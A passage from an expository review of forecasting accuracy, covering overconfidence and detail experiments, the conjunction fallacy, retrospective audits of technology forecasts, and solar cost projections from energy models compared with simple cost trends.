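Guessing would have produced 20% correct answers. The judges' confidence was 7 percentage points too high at the start and 25 points too high at the end, although they had learned almost nothing that helped them answer. Each new part of the file made it easier to picture the young man and so to find support for an answer.

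Oskamp's questions were very hard, which matters because overconfidence varies with difficulty. Plous's textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* (1993) describes an experiment in which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people market reports on 12 stocks and asked whether each would rise or fall. Their predictions were right 47% of the time, and their average confidence was 65%. From this and similar studies, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that overconfidence is greatest when people do little better than chance, and shrinks as accuracy rises towards 80%. Where the evidence does predict the outcome, more of it should raise both accuracy and confidence. The danger that confidence will rise without accuracy is greatest when little of the evidence bears on the answer, as with many long-range political and economic questions.

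Extra information can also reduce accuracy. Kelly describes an experiment by Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007) in which people predicted the winners of basketball games from the teams' win-loss records and half-time scores. Participants who also learned the teams' names did worse. A famous name has some predictive value on its own, but a team's record already reflects most of what makes it famous, so people counted the same strength twice.

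However, irrelevant facts can make people less certain. Kelly also cites an experiment by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981), in which social work students judged how likely a client was to be a child abuser. They rated the danger as lower when irrelevant facts were added, such as that he managed a hardware store. Psychologists call this dilution. It might help an overconfident forecaster by accident, but it weakens the influence of useful facts as well as misleading ones.

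### Predicting the score as well as the winner

Detailed forecasts look more expert than vague ones. *The Devil Is in the Specificity* (Yoon, Suk and colleagues, 2013) tested whether working out the details helps people with the main question. In data from a South Korean sports-betting company, people who bet on the exact score of a football match were worse at predicting which side would win than people who bet only on the result. The journal abstract reports 19 billion bets, but the Association for Psychological Science's press release, *When Deciding How to Bet, Less Detailed Information May Be Better*, reports 1.9 billion. Either number is large enough to rule out luck. But the bettors chose their own type of bet, and people who like long odds may differ from the rest in other ways.

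The researchers therefore ran three laboratory studies, in which 65, 86 and 100 participants predicted the results of 16 to 18 matches. Again, people who predicted scores were worse at predicting winners. According to Scientific American, relying on a general impression of the teams was associated with successful predictions, while detailed knowledge, such as the strength of a team's defence, did not help.

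Part of this result could come from how the predictions were scored. Suppose the home team has a 45% chance of winning and a 28% chance of drawing. Its wins are spread over many scores, such as 1–0, 2–0 and 2–1, so the single most likely score may still be 1–1. Someone who sensibly gives 1–1 as the score is then counted as predicting a draw, even if they think a home win is the most likely result.

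Kelly and Joseph Simmons, the dissertation's supervisor, found other problems. Yoon and colleagues paid the two groups for different things, and people who earn money only for an exact score may not try hard because the chance of success is small. Typing two numbers also makes accidental errors more likely than choosing a team does. Because a good pick can still lose, the results of so few matches are a noisy measure of how wisely people chose.

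In 19 experiments, Kelly and Simmons asked about 10,900 people to predict 724 professional games, mostly of baseball, ice hockey and basketball. They counted a pick as wise if it matched the betting favourite. In all but the first experiment, people who predicted the score also picked a winner separately, which removes the problem of the 1–1 draw. From the fourth experiment on, everyone was paid only for picking winners correctly. Some groups predicted a different detail instead of the score.

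| Detail that people predicted | Favourite chosen by people who predicted only the winner | Favourite chosen by people who also predicted the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Final score (19 experiments) | 65.5% | 63.0% |
| Another relevant detail, such as hits, free throws or saves (6 experiments) | 64.9% | 63.1% |
| An irrelevant detail, such as the temperature outside an indoor arena (5 experiments) | 71.2% | 71.0% |

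Predicting the score or another relevant detail made people slightly less likely to choose the favourite. Predicting an irrelevant detail had no clear effect, which suggests that tiredness and the extra typing weren't to blame. (The score row also includes a few groups that gave only a score, as in Yoon and colleagues' studies.)

Yoon and colleagues thought that people who predicted scores did worse because they thought too hard. Kelly and Simmons tested this in three experiments by offering four or five times the usual bonus on half the games. People said they had thought harder about those games, but their picks were no worse, and those who reported more careful thought overall did slightly better. People who predicted only the winner gave considerable weight to the teams' records and home advantage. People who had just predicted the score gave less weight to both, presumably because they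 were thinking about pitchers and batters. A good analyst would use that information too, but the teams' records already reflect most of it.

A talk by Kelly and Simmons (2014), *Making detailed predictions makes predictions worse*, gives a tentative clue about how this happens. In three experiments, people imagined the same game played 100 times and said how often each team would win. In these imagined records, people who had predicted scores named the favourite in just over 61% of games, about as often as everyone else. But when they predicted the actual game, they named the favourite only 58.4% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people who had predicted only the winner. They seem to have kept a sound view of how the teams would usually do and then decided that this game would be different. In a dissertation covering more experiments, however, Kelly found no consistent evidence from the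 imagined records about how people made their predictions.

The effect is reliable but small. Favourites won 57.7% of the games, so switching a pick from the favourite to the underdog lowers the chance of being right by about 15 points. Making 2.5 fewer wise picks per hundred games therefore means about 0.4 fewer correct predictions, or one extra mistake in roughly 260 games. The talk also includes three experiments on American football that found no significant differences, and in one of them the two groups were practically identical. The title of the journal version, *When does making detailed predictions make predictions worse?* (2016), is a better question than whether detail is always harmful. The effect should be largest where a simple indicator, such as a team's record, already contains most of the useful information and the details distract from it.

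### Why a detailed story seems likely

Adding a detail to a forecast can never make it more likely to come true. An election in May caused by a budget crisis is still an election in May, so it cannot be more likely than an election in May for any reason. People who judge the more detailed forecast more likely commit the conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983).

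Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is Linda, a fictional woman who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. When they asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, 85% said that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, rather than just a bank teller. Some critics think that readers take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, in which case the answer makes sense. The wording does matter. In another of their problems, about heart attacks among men of different ages, 65% of people made the error when asked for percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description.

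In the most relevant test for forecasting, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at an international congress on forecasting in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations that year. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%, more than three times as high, when the scenario included the invasion as a cause.

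Each analyst saw only one version, so no individual analyst gave contradictory estimates. Perhaps the analysts who saw only the suspension didn't think of Poland, and the mention of an invasion alerted the others to a real possibility. The comparison proves that the two estimates can't both be right, but not which is wrong. Adding detail can also make an event seem less likely. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) found this effect in six studies, especially when people already had the details in mind, because a complicated description is harder to take in. A detail that supplies a missing cause probably adds more to a story's credibility than one that readers could have supplied themselves.

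Long justifications often have the form of a story with several steps. Suppose a memo predicts that a country will hold an early election. The budget will fail, a small party will then leave the government, the prime minister will lose a confidence vote, the parties will fail to form a new coalition, and the president will dissolve parliament. If each step has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is

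0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

The memo's story will probably not come true, even though each step is likely. With ten steps and a 90% chance at each step, the chance that all ten happen is only about 35%. A reader who checks the steps one at a time and finds each convincing may finish the memo about 80% sure of the whole story.

Multiplying is valid only if each 80% assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If the memo's author estimated each step separately, the answer depends on how correlated the steps are. If a single cause, such as a collapse in the government's support, determined whether all five happened or none did, the chance of the whole story could be as high as 80%. If the steps tend to exclude one another, it could be much lower than 33%. So a critic who multiplies the probabilities without checking what each one assumes can be as wrong as the author.

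### Other routes to the same outcome

The 33% in the example is the chance of that particular sequence, but an election could happen in other ways. The prime minister might resign over a scandal, or call an early vote because the polls look good. If these other routes together have a 30% chance of leading to an election when the budget sequence doesn't happen, the total chance of an election is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.30, or about 53%. This is the usual reply to people who dismiss a long argument by multiplying its steps. It is correct whenever the outcome has several possible causes, but not for a project that needs every part to work, such as a rocket launch.

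The reply holds only if the forecaster counts the other routes, and people often forget them. Kelly describes a 1978 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein in which people estimated why a car might fail, using a diagram called a fault tree. It listed causes such as a dead battery or a defective fuel system, with a final category for all other problems. When the researchers left out some of the causes, people should have moved the missing probability to the final category, but they moved far too little of it. An outcome with many causes therefore seems less likely when the diagram names only a few, and people pay too much attention to the causes it does name. In the Canadian scenario exercise, by contrast, Tetlock's experts judged many named branches one at a time, and their probabilities added up to far more than 100%.

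When people plan, they usually picture things going right and overlook other possibilities, such as a traffic jam, a cold or a competing deadline. Kelly cites research by Buehler and Griffin (2003) on how long people expected to take over Christmas shopping and class assignments. Participants who first thought about their plans made less accurate predictions than those who did not. Few people thought about how long such tasks had taken them before, although those times already include unplanned delays.

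Extra thought can also reduce the problem if people use it to consider the missing possibilities. In a 1988 study by Dubé-Rioux and Russo, also described by Kelly, people who listed their own examples of "all other problems" gave better estimates, but they did not seem to do this unless asked. In the election example, a second page on how the budget might fail would make the reader more confident without adding information about other routes to an election. A list of ways the government could fall, a list of ways it could survive, and a count of how often similar governments have lasted would take no more space and would give the forecaster reasons to change the estimate.

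## Technology forecasts from the 1960s to the 2000s, checked afterwards

In short laboratory tasks, people give short reasons for their answers. Futurists, think tanks and government agencies have published whole books of forecasts for dates decades ahead, often with long supporting arguments. Many of those dates have now passed, and several researchers have counted how many of the forecasts came true. The hit rates they report range from 3% to 76%, partly because they disagree about what counts as a hit.

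### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn co-founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which drew on five years of the institute's work. It lists a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities grade the list. They used a five-point scale:

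1. "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that came true)
2. "Okay" (a good prediction that came true)
3. "Not Yet"
4. "Oops"
5. "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?")

A forecast counted as correct if its average rating was 2 or lower. This rule is strict, because a forecast failed even if seven experts chose "Okay" and only one chose "Not Yet". About 45% of the forecasts passed.

The highest ratings went to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to home receivers, and lasers with many uses. The lowest went to human hibernation (for hours or for months), nuclear explosives for mining and power generation, and cheap missile defence. Albright also sorted the list into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with about 50% or less in every other field.

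Albright's explanation is that computing and communication equipment had been getting steadily better and cheaper, and that anyone could see this in 1967. Each improvement made new uses possible, and each fall in cost let more people experiment, which led to further improvements. Albright advises forecasters to look for sustained trends like this.

It is hard to know in advance which trends will last. The economist John Kay looked back at the same forecasts in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). Kay says the Hudson Institute projected the past pace of change in materials, transport and drugs, and anyone who did that in 1966 would have expected far more than happened. Such a projection would have been too low only in electronics. Trend extrapolation may therefore explain many of the misses as well as the hits. Albright's point about falling costs gives a reason to expect one trend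 to continue, but Albright identified it after the results were known.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each innovation had "a great likelihood" of arriving by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers whether this might mean something milder than a 90% chance for each item. The chance should still be above 83%, because the book describes a shorter list of "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which allows for chances as high as 83%. If they meant 90%, their average Brier score was about 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. Tetlock's political experts were less overconfident, as they were right about 70% of the time when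 they said 90%.

The list of a hundred takes up only five pages of the book, so most items are a single phrase with no argument of their own. Albright's grading therefore shows how well a respected research programme forecast technology, but not whether the items with more reasoning behind them were more accurate.

### Comparing methods and time horizons

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared forecasts from many sources. Their work grew out of a project that the Tauri Group, a consulting firm, did for the US Defense Department. The researchers recorded nine attributes of each forecast, such as its method, time horizon and field, then checked whether and when the predicted event had happened.

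A forecast counted as a success if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. This rule gives long forecasts more room for error, since the window is 12 years wide for a 20-year forecast and less than two years wide for a three-year one. Even so, Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) reports that Fye and colleagues found a success rate of 38% to 39% for horizons of up to ten years and only 14% for longer ones.

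Only two of the nine attributes, method and horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. Methods that relied on expert opinion did best on a different measure, the share of predicted events that had happened, whether or not they happened on time. Fye and colleagues conclude that expert opinion is better for predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are better for predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest, but the reason is unclear from the data.

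Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

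The Tauri Group later repeated its exercise on a larger scale. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055. Forecasts based on numeric trends were again more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts more accurate than long-term ones. But the analysts could not build a model that predicted a forecast's accuracy from its recorded attributes, which did not include the quality of its argument. They concluded that the remaining variation in accuracy came from chance or from things they had not recorded.

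### Long forecasts from serious documents

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), commissioned a follow-up from Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins extracted 769 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more from 16 documents and checked 435 of them. The documents include reports by the United Nations and NASA, the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth*, and *The Year 2000*.

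Muehlhauser chose the documents using criteria listed in notes published by Open Philanthropy. Ideally, the writers had put in substantial effort, offered several lines of argument and thoughtful caveats, and written for a demanding audience. A careful reader would have been most inclined to trust these forecasts. By the 30% rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (about 35%) succeeded.

| Method | Successes | Success rate | Average timing error, if the event happened | Documents |
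|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 of 80 | 48% | 5.4 years | 3 |
| Qualitative trends | 15 of 37 | 41% | 7.3 years | 1 |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 5.0 years | 5 |
| Scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% | 6.7 years | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% | 10.1 years | 1 |

Forecasts based on quantitative trends clearly did better than those based on scenarios or expert opinion, but not clearly better than those based on models, which had a lower success rate but slightly smaller timing errors. Models did about as well as extending a trend line, though they usually take far more work to build and explain.

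The results in the table depend on the choice of documents as much as on the forecasting method. Every forecast in the expert row comes from a single 1964 report by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military. Some of these forecasts were worded so loosely that Mullins's researchers suspected they had misunderstood them. For example, one predicted that the military would use a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. The quantitative row combines a NASA report that was right 68% of the time with a UN agriculture report that was right 20% of the time. A different choice of three documents could have moved the quantitative method to the top or the bottom of the table.

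Mullins also concludes that every method beat a random guess, which she calculated would succeed 21% of the time. However, the statistical test checked only whether any method was significantly worse than guessing. Expert opinion passed with a success rate of 17% because the shortfall from 21% could have been due to chance. Muehlhauser is also not convinced by the 21% benchmark.

In Mullins's sample, 37% of technology forecasts succeeded, and the success rate did not fall as the horizon lengthened. In Fye and colleagues' sample, 14% of forecasts with horizons beyond ten years succeeded. The difference may mean that careful documents contain better long-range forecasts. It is the only sign of such an effect in any of these audits, and it is weak evidence, because the two samples differ in date, source and subject, and nobody applied Muehlhauser's criteria to the documents in the older sample.

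Mullins's scoring also has problems that Open Philanthropy noticed only after the study was finished. The scoring treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that NASA's deep-space stations would have in 1985, but it counted as a failure because the stations already had them in 1972. A 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women in employment at 55.2% in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, but the forecast failed because the share had reached 55% in 1985, just too early for the 30% rule. Other forecasts say that something will not happen, so they have no date to score. Open Philanthropy warns against drawing major conclusions from the study.

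### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, found a much higher success rate for forecasts that looked even further ahead. They collected 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholarly book, an Army study, and *The War in 2020*, a novel by the Army intelligence officer Ralph Peters.

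Ten senior Army scientists rated the predictions in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A prediction was entirely true if, by 2020, any developed country had a tested working system, a company was selling one, or someone was using one even experimentally. It didn't matter whether armies had adopted it. Where the ratings differed, Kott and Perconti settled on the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the scientists who knew the field best. The average score was 0.76.

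| Type of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons that hit targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons that hit targets in sight | 0.50 |

The first three categories together averaged 0.87 and the other four 0.65, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Albright found a similar split. Forecasts about information technology have been more accurate than forecasts about machines such as vehicles and weapons, regardless of who made them or how they were justified. A detailed old forecast about computers that proved accurate may therefore owe its accuracy to its subject rather than its detail.

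We can learn little about the forecasters from the gap between 76% here and 14% in Fye and colleagues' long-range sample, because the scoring rules are so different. Kott and Perconti count a forecast as correct even if the technology arrived fifteen years early, and a single experimental system anywhere in the world is enough. They also didn't check how close each technology already was when the forecaster wrote about it, or count the important technologies that all five sources missed. Their most generous measure, which 89% of the predictions meet, counts any prediction that pointed to an area with significant progress and continuing research, so a forecast can meet it indefinitely without coming true.

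The way the researchers handled the text matters most for judging the value of justifications. When a source said that a technology might be available by 2020 if research in another area went well, they rewrote this as a statement that it would be available. They also had to ignore the long discussion of uncertainties in the book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon. For this reason they declined to compare the five sources with one another, so the study doesn't show whether a book of technical analysis was more accurate than a thriller. They call the accuracy of some of the novel's technologies "uncanny" and credit Peters's job in Army intelligence, which may have given him knowledge that he used without writing down an argument.

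### Two readings of the popular futurists

In *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, looked at predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, usually for 30 to 50 years ahead or more. Asimov got about half right, including some that were far from obvious, such as his 1964 prediction that people would use telephone screens to study documents and photographs and read passages from books. Clarke was right about as often, but his successes were less impressive. Heinlein got about 35% right.

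Karnofsky was interested in these writers because people doubt that anyone can forecast the effects of AI decades ahead. He thinks the comparison is unfair to modern AI forecasts because the writers put much less work into weighing arguments, and if casual predictions did this well, careful ones should do better. There is little evidence that careful forecasts do better. About a third of the forecasts in Mullins's sample succeeded, though they were careful work by well-funded institutions. The scoring was stricter, so this does not show that the institutions were worse than the novelists, but it gives no sign that the extra effort made forecasts much more accurate. Karnofsky also concedes on his blog, Cold Takes, that he has no clear numerical benchmark for "fine".

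In the same year, the programmer Dan Luu reached the opposite conclusion in *Futurist predictions*, which graded well-known futurists and described what each had relied on. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right. Luu says he treated quantum physics, computers and biotechnology as cures for everything and expected them all to improve exponentially. The designer Buckminster Fuller relied on what Luu calls "cocktail party ideas", a superficial acquaintance with the subject. Luu argues that people with specific, checkable reasons did better than people with one sweeping theory. This is close to Tetlock's contrast between foxes and hedgehogs. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, adds that Luu takes the poor record as evidence against today's attempts to foresee problems decades away.

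Luu avoided choosing famous failures by taking the futurists from Wikipedia's list. But Luu both graded the predictions and described the reasoning, knowing how things had turned out, so other biases remain. "Exponential progress" sounds like a sweeping theory when the predictions failed, but the same belief about computer chips in 1967 would have looked like a sound reading of the data. A fair test would need one person to grade the reasoning without knowing the outcomes and another to grade the outcomes without reading the arguments.

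The sample is also small. Luu could not score Fuller because there were too few predictions, and most of the designer Jacque Fresco's were for dates too far away to check. John Naisbitt, who wrote *Megatrends*, was too vague to score, though Luu thinks his broad picture was better than nearly all the other futurists'. Even with ten usable scores, the correlation between quality of reasoning and accuracy would have to exceed about .63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In the 2026 tournament study, which had far more people and questions, the reasoning score's correlation with accuracy reached .51 for forecasters over a whole season. So even if Luu is right about specific reasons, ten futurists would probably be too few to show it.

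Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about grading. Luu criticised Karnofsky's analysis in an appendix, and *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to that appendix, says that its author would evaluate track records quite differently from Luu. A lenient grader and a strict one can grade a loosely worded prediction differently even when they agree on the facts.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

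Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that we can learn very little from past long-range forecasts. Many are too vague to check. A 1964 forecast predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not define how accurate a reliable forecast is. Another from that year predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet made this true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at 232 million, but Mullins's team found two sources for the actual number that disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

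Most old forecasts also lack probabilities, so auditors cannot check their calibration or calculate a Brier score. Words such as "likely" are too vague to replace numbers. Open Philanthropy's notes repeat a story from Tetlock and Gardner about the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

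An audit can count correct predictions, but safe predictions raise the count, so Muehlhauser looks for a baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a simple extrapolation of the past trend. Old forecasts rarely come with either. Nobody knows how many of Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations an ordinary engineer would have predicted in 1967, so it is unclear whether 45% is a good result.

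Selective memory also distorts the record. In 2014, newspapers praised Asimov's 1964 predictions as highly accurate, but Kott and Perconti knew of no one who had counted the misses. Karnofsky's figure of about half includes the misses. Hit rates also depend on who does the grading. The futurist who writes the blog Andy Hinesight reports a hit rate of about 67% for their own and colleagues' forecasts, and Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his own. Outside graders gave Kahn and Wiener 45%.

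Audits that work through whole documents avoid picking famous cases, but they lose many forecasts. Mullins could verify only 57% of the usable ones. Her rules also excluded causal forecasts and those with words such as "perhaps", although this removed only eight. Kott and Perconti kept forecasts with such words but deleted the qualifications. Both procedures discard evidence of how a writer handles doubt, which is one of the more useful clues to accuracy in tournament rationales.

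### Which audits examined the reasoning

Only Luu examined the forecasters' reasoning, working alone and already knowing the outcomes. Fye and colleagues recorded the forecasting method, as did Mullins, but method is a proxy for how sophisticated the justification was. A trend extrapolation would be classified the same way whether its explanation ran to one sentence or fifty pages. Wise used another proxy, the forecaster's expertise. Albright compared fields of technology, as did Kott and Perconti, and Karnofsky judged how impressive the correct forecasts were, so none of these three studies measured the justifications.

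Muehlhauser came closest to selecting for good justification when he chose Mullins's documents, but he looked for effort and argument in all of them, so the sample has no careless documents to compare with the careful ones. Someone could still grade the reasoning behind each of the 435 forecasts, since Mullins published spreadsheets of the forecasts and the evidence used to check them. The graders would need to be unaware of how the forecasts turned out, and such people are hard to find for questions about world population or satellite television. Using a language model would raise the same problem, since its training data covers those years.

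## Solar power costs: detailed energy models against a simple trend

Forecasts of solar costs for the 2010s are among the few old technology forecasts that let a reader compare an elaborate justification with a plain one for the same quantity and date. The elaborate forecasts came from integrated assessment models, which are large computer models that link the economy, the energy system and the climate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, relies on them heavily. The plain forecasts came from the rule that solar gets cheaper by about the same percentage every year.

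*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 model projections of the cost of installing solar systems, made by nine teams for a comparison project. On average, the projected cost fell by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none showed a fall as fast as 6%. The actual cost fell by 15% a year.

The table shows how a $100 price changes over ten years at each rate. The third row continues the trend reported in *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), which found that the price of solar modules (the panels themselves) had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980.

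| | Yearly fall | Price in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average model projection | 2.6% | $77 |
| Fastest model projection | just under 6% | $54 |
| Long-run trend in module prices | about 10% | $35 |
| What happened | 15% | $20 |

The average projection was nearly four times too high. The model runs covered a range of climate policies, so the projection with the fastest cost decline is a fairer test, and it was still 2.7 times too high. The trend was also too high, but by less than a factor of two. This comparison is rough, because modules are only part of the cost of a solar installation and the 10% figure uses prices up to 2013. But Way and colleagues also cite a 2010 forecast of 2020 solar costs, based on a similar rule, that was far more accurate than any model projection made at the time.

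### Moore's law and Wright's law

In its original form, Moore's law is the prediction by Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Researchers now use the name for any cost that falls by a constant fraction each year:

p(t) = p(0) × (1 − r)^t

Here p(0) is the cost today, t is the number of years and r is the fraction by which the cost falls each year. If r = 0.10, the cost after ten years is 35% of today's cost.

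Wright's law dates from 1936, when Theodore Wright proposed it for aircraft. It ties cost to production instead of time:

p = p(0) × (x / x(0))^(−w)

Here x is the total number of units ever made, so each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). Creutzig (2017), in *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, estimates that the cost of solar modules falls about 23% per doubling, so w is about 0.38.

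The two laws produce the same forecast when production grows by a steady percentage. By Creutzig's figures, solar capacity grew an average of 38% a year between 1998 and 2010, so it doubled about every 2.2 years. A 23% fall with each doubling is about 11% a year, close to the trend in module prices.

Under Moore's law, solar costs fall regardless of policy, while under Wright's law, building more solar makes it cheaper. The two laws' forecasts also diverge once growth slows. Growth must slow because, at current rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* They expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's.

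### Testing the rules on past data

Researchers can test a rule like this by back-testing, which means making a forecast using only the data available in some past year and comparing it with what happened. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues did this for six formulas and 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The gaps between formulas were about a tenth as large as the gaps between technologies, so accuracy depended much more on the technology than on the formula.

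The most complicated formulas made poor forecasts. One combined Wright's law and Moore's law, and it fitted past data closely but made such large and erratic errors on later years that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. This is overfitting, in which a formula with more adjustable parts matches both the underlying trend and random variation in the data.

Farmer and Lafond used an even plainer version of Moore's law. They took the latest price, worked out the average yearly change over the previous five years, and assumed it would continue. This gave them 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. They also worked out how wrong such forecasts should be. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, the average squared error should grow in proportion to

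τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from random shocks that accumulate year after year, and the second from misjudging the trend. For a ten-year forecast, the sum is 30 when the trend is estimated from five past changes and about 13 when it is estimated from 33. Actual squared errors were about twice what the formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones at nearly every horizon. A forecaster using the rule can state how far off the forecast is likely to be, which few older technology forecasts did.

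One of their forecasts has already come due. Modules cost $0.82 a watt in 2013, and the rule implies about $0.30 ten years later. Baumgärtner and Farmer give a typical price for 2023 of $0.26. (The first two figures are in 2013 dollars and the last is in 2020 dollars, which makes the forecast look slightly better than it was.)

These back-tests make the rules look more accurate than they would be in real use, for two reasons. First, Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, which included years that a forecaster in the past could not have seen. One of the 13 was nuclear power, whose cost had risen. Way and colleagues say that the costs of most technologies stay roughly flat, so a forecaster has to know which technologies are getting cheaper. For solar in 2010 that was easy, since prices had been falling for decades.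 Second, the researchers tested Wright's law with the amounts that companies actually went on to produce, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Moore's law doesn't need production figures, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found it only slightly less accurate than Wright's.

Even with a simple trend, the forecaster has to choose how many years of data to use. Nagy and colleagues note that solar costs rose for a few years before 2009 as materials became more expensive. Someone who extended only those years would have predicted rising prices just before the steepest fall on record. Farmer and Lafond found that errors shrank as they used more years of data, up to the 16 they tested.

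*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, describes a 2021 comparison of expert judgment with Moore's and Wright's laws on six energy technologies. All the methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

A solar forecast written in 2010 could have read, in full, "Module prices have fallen by about 10% a year for thirty years, so they should be about a third of today's level in 2020." This rationale rests on thirty years of prices and anyone can check it, though it rates poorly on the measures that tournament researchers use because it has no opposing points or sources. Later back-tests added evidence from dozens of other technologies, and a forecaster could cite them in one more sentence.

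### Why the models missed

Many of the large models also included Wright's law, but their builders added limits to it. In these models, cheaper solar leads to more building, which lowers the cost further. Without limits, this loop can make a model project solar spreading faster than anyone could physically install it. To prevent that, modellers capped solar's growth rate or set a minimum cost for it.

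Both kinds of limit make solar look more expensive. Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for floor costs, and they found that actual prices had repeatedly fallen below the assumed floors. According to LUT University in Finland, most of the models used by the IPCC assumed that solar would still cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt in 2050. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA 2025) reports that new plants cost an average of $691 per kilowatt in 2024.

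The models also underestimated solar's growth. Creutzig reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose projections many modellers use as a reference, expected growth of 16% to 32% a year between 1998 and 2010, when actual growth was 38%. The models represented climate policy simply, for example as a single carbon price, and left out Germany's guaranteed payments for solar electricity and homeowners willing to pay extra for panels on their own roofs. Projections by the environmental group Greenpeace were also too low, so dislike of solar can't be the whole explanation.

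Wright's law gives a sense of how cautious the projections were. At 23% per doubling, the average model projection, a fall of 23% in ten years, corresponds to a single doubling of all the solar ever installed. Output had been doubling about every two years. (This assumes that the rest of the installation gets cheaper as fast as the modules do, which Baumgärtner and Farmer find has been roughly true since 1990.)

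A single assumption can have a large effect on the results of such a model. Creutzig and colleagues put up-to-date solar costs into REMIND, one of the main integrated assessment models. With a pessimistic floor cost, solar supplied 30% of the world's electricity in 2050, and with a more optimistic one, up to 50%. A reader of a report based on the model could easily miss this assumption among many pages about the economy, climate and energy system.

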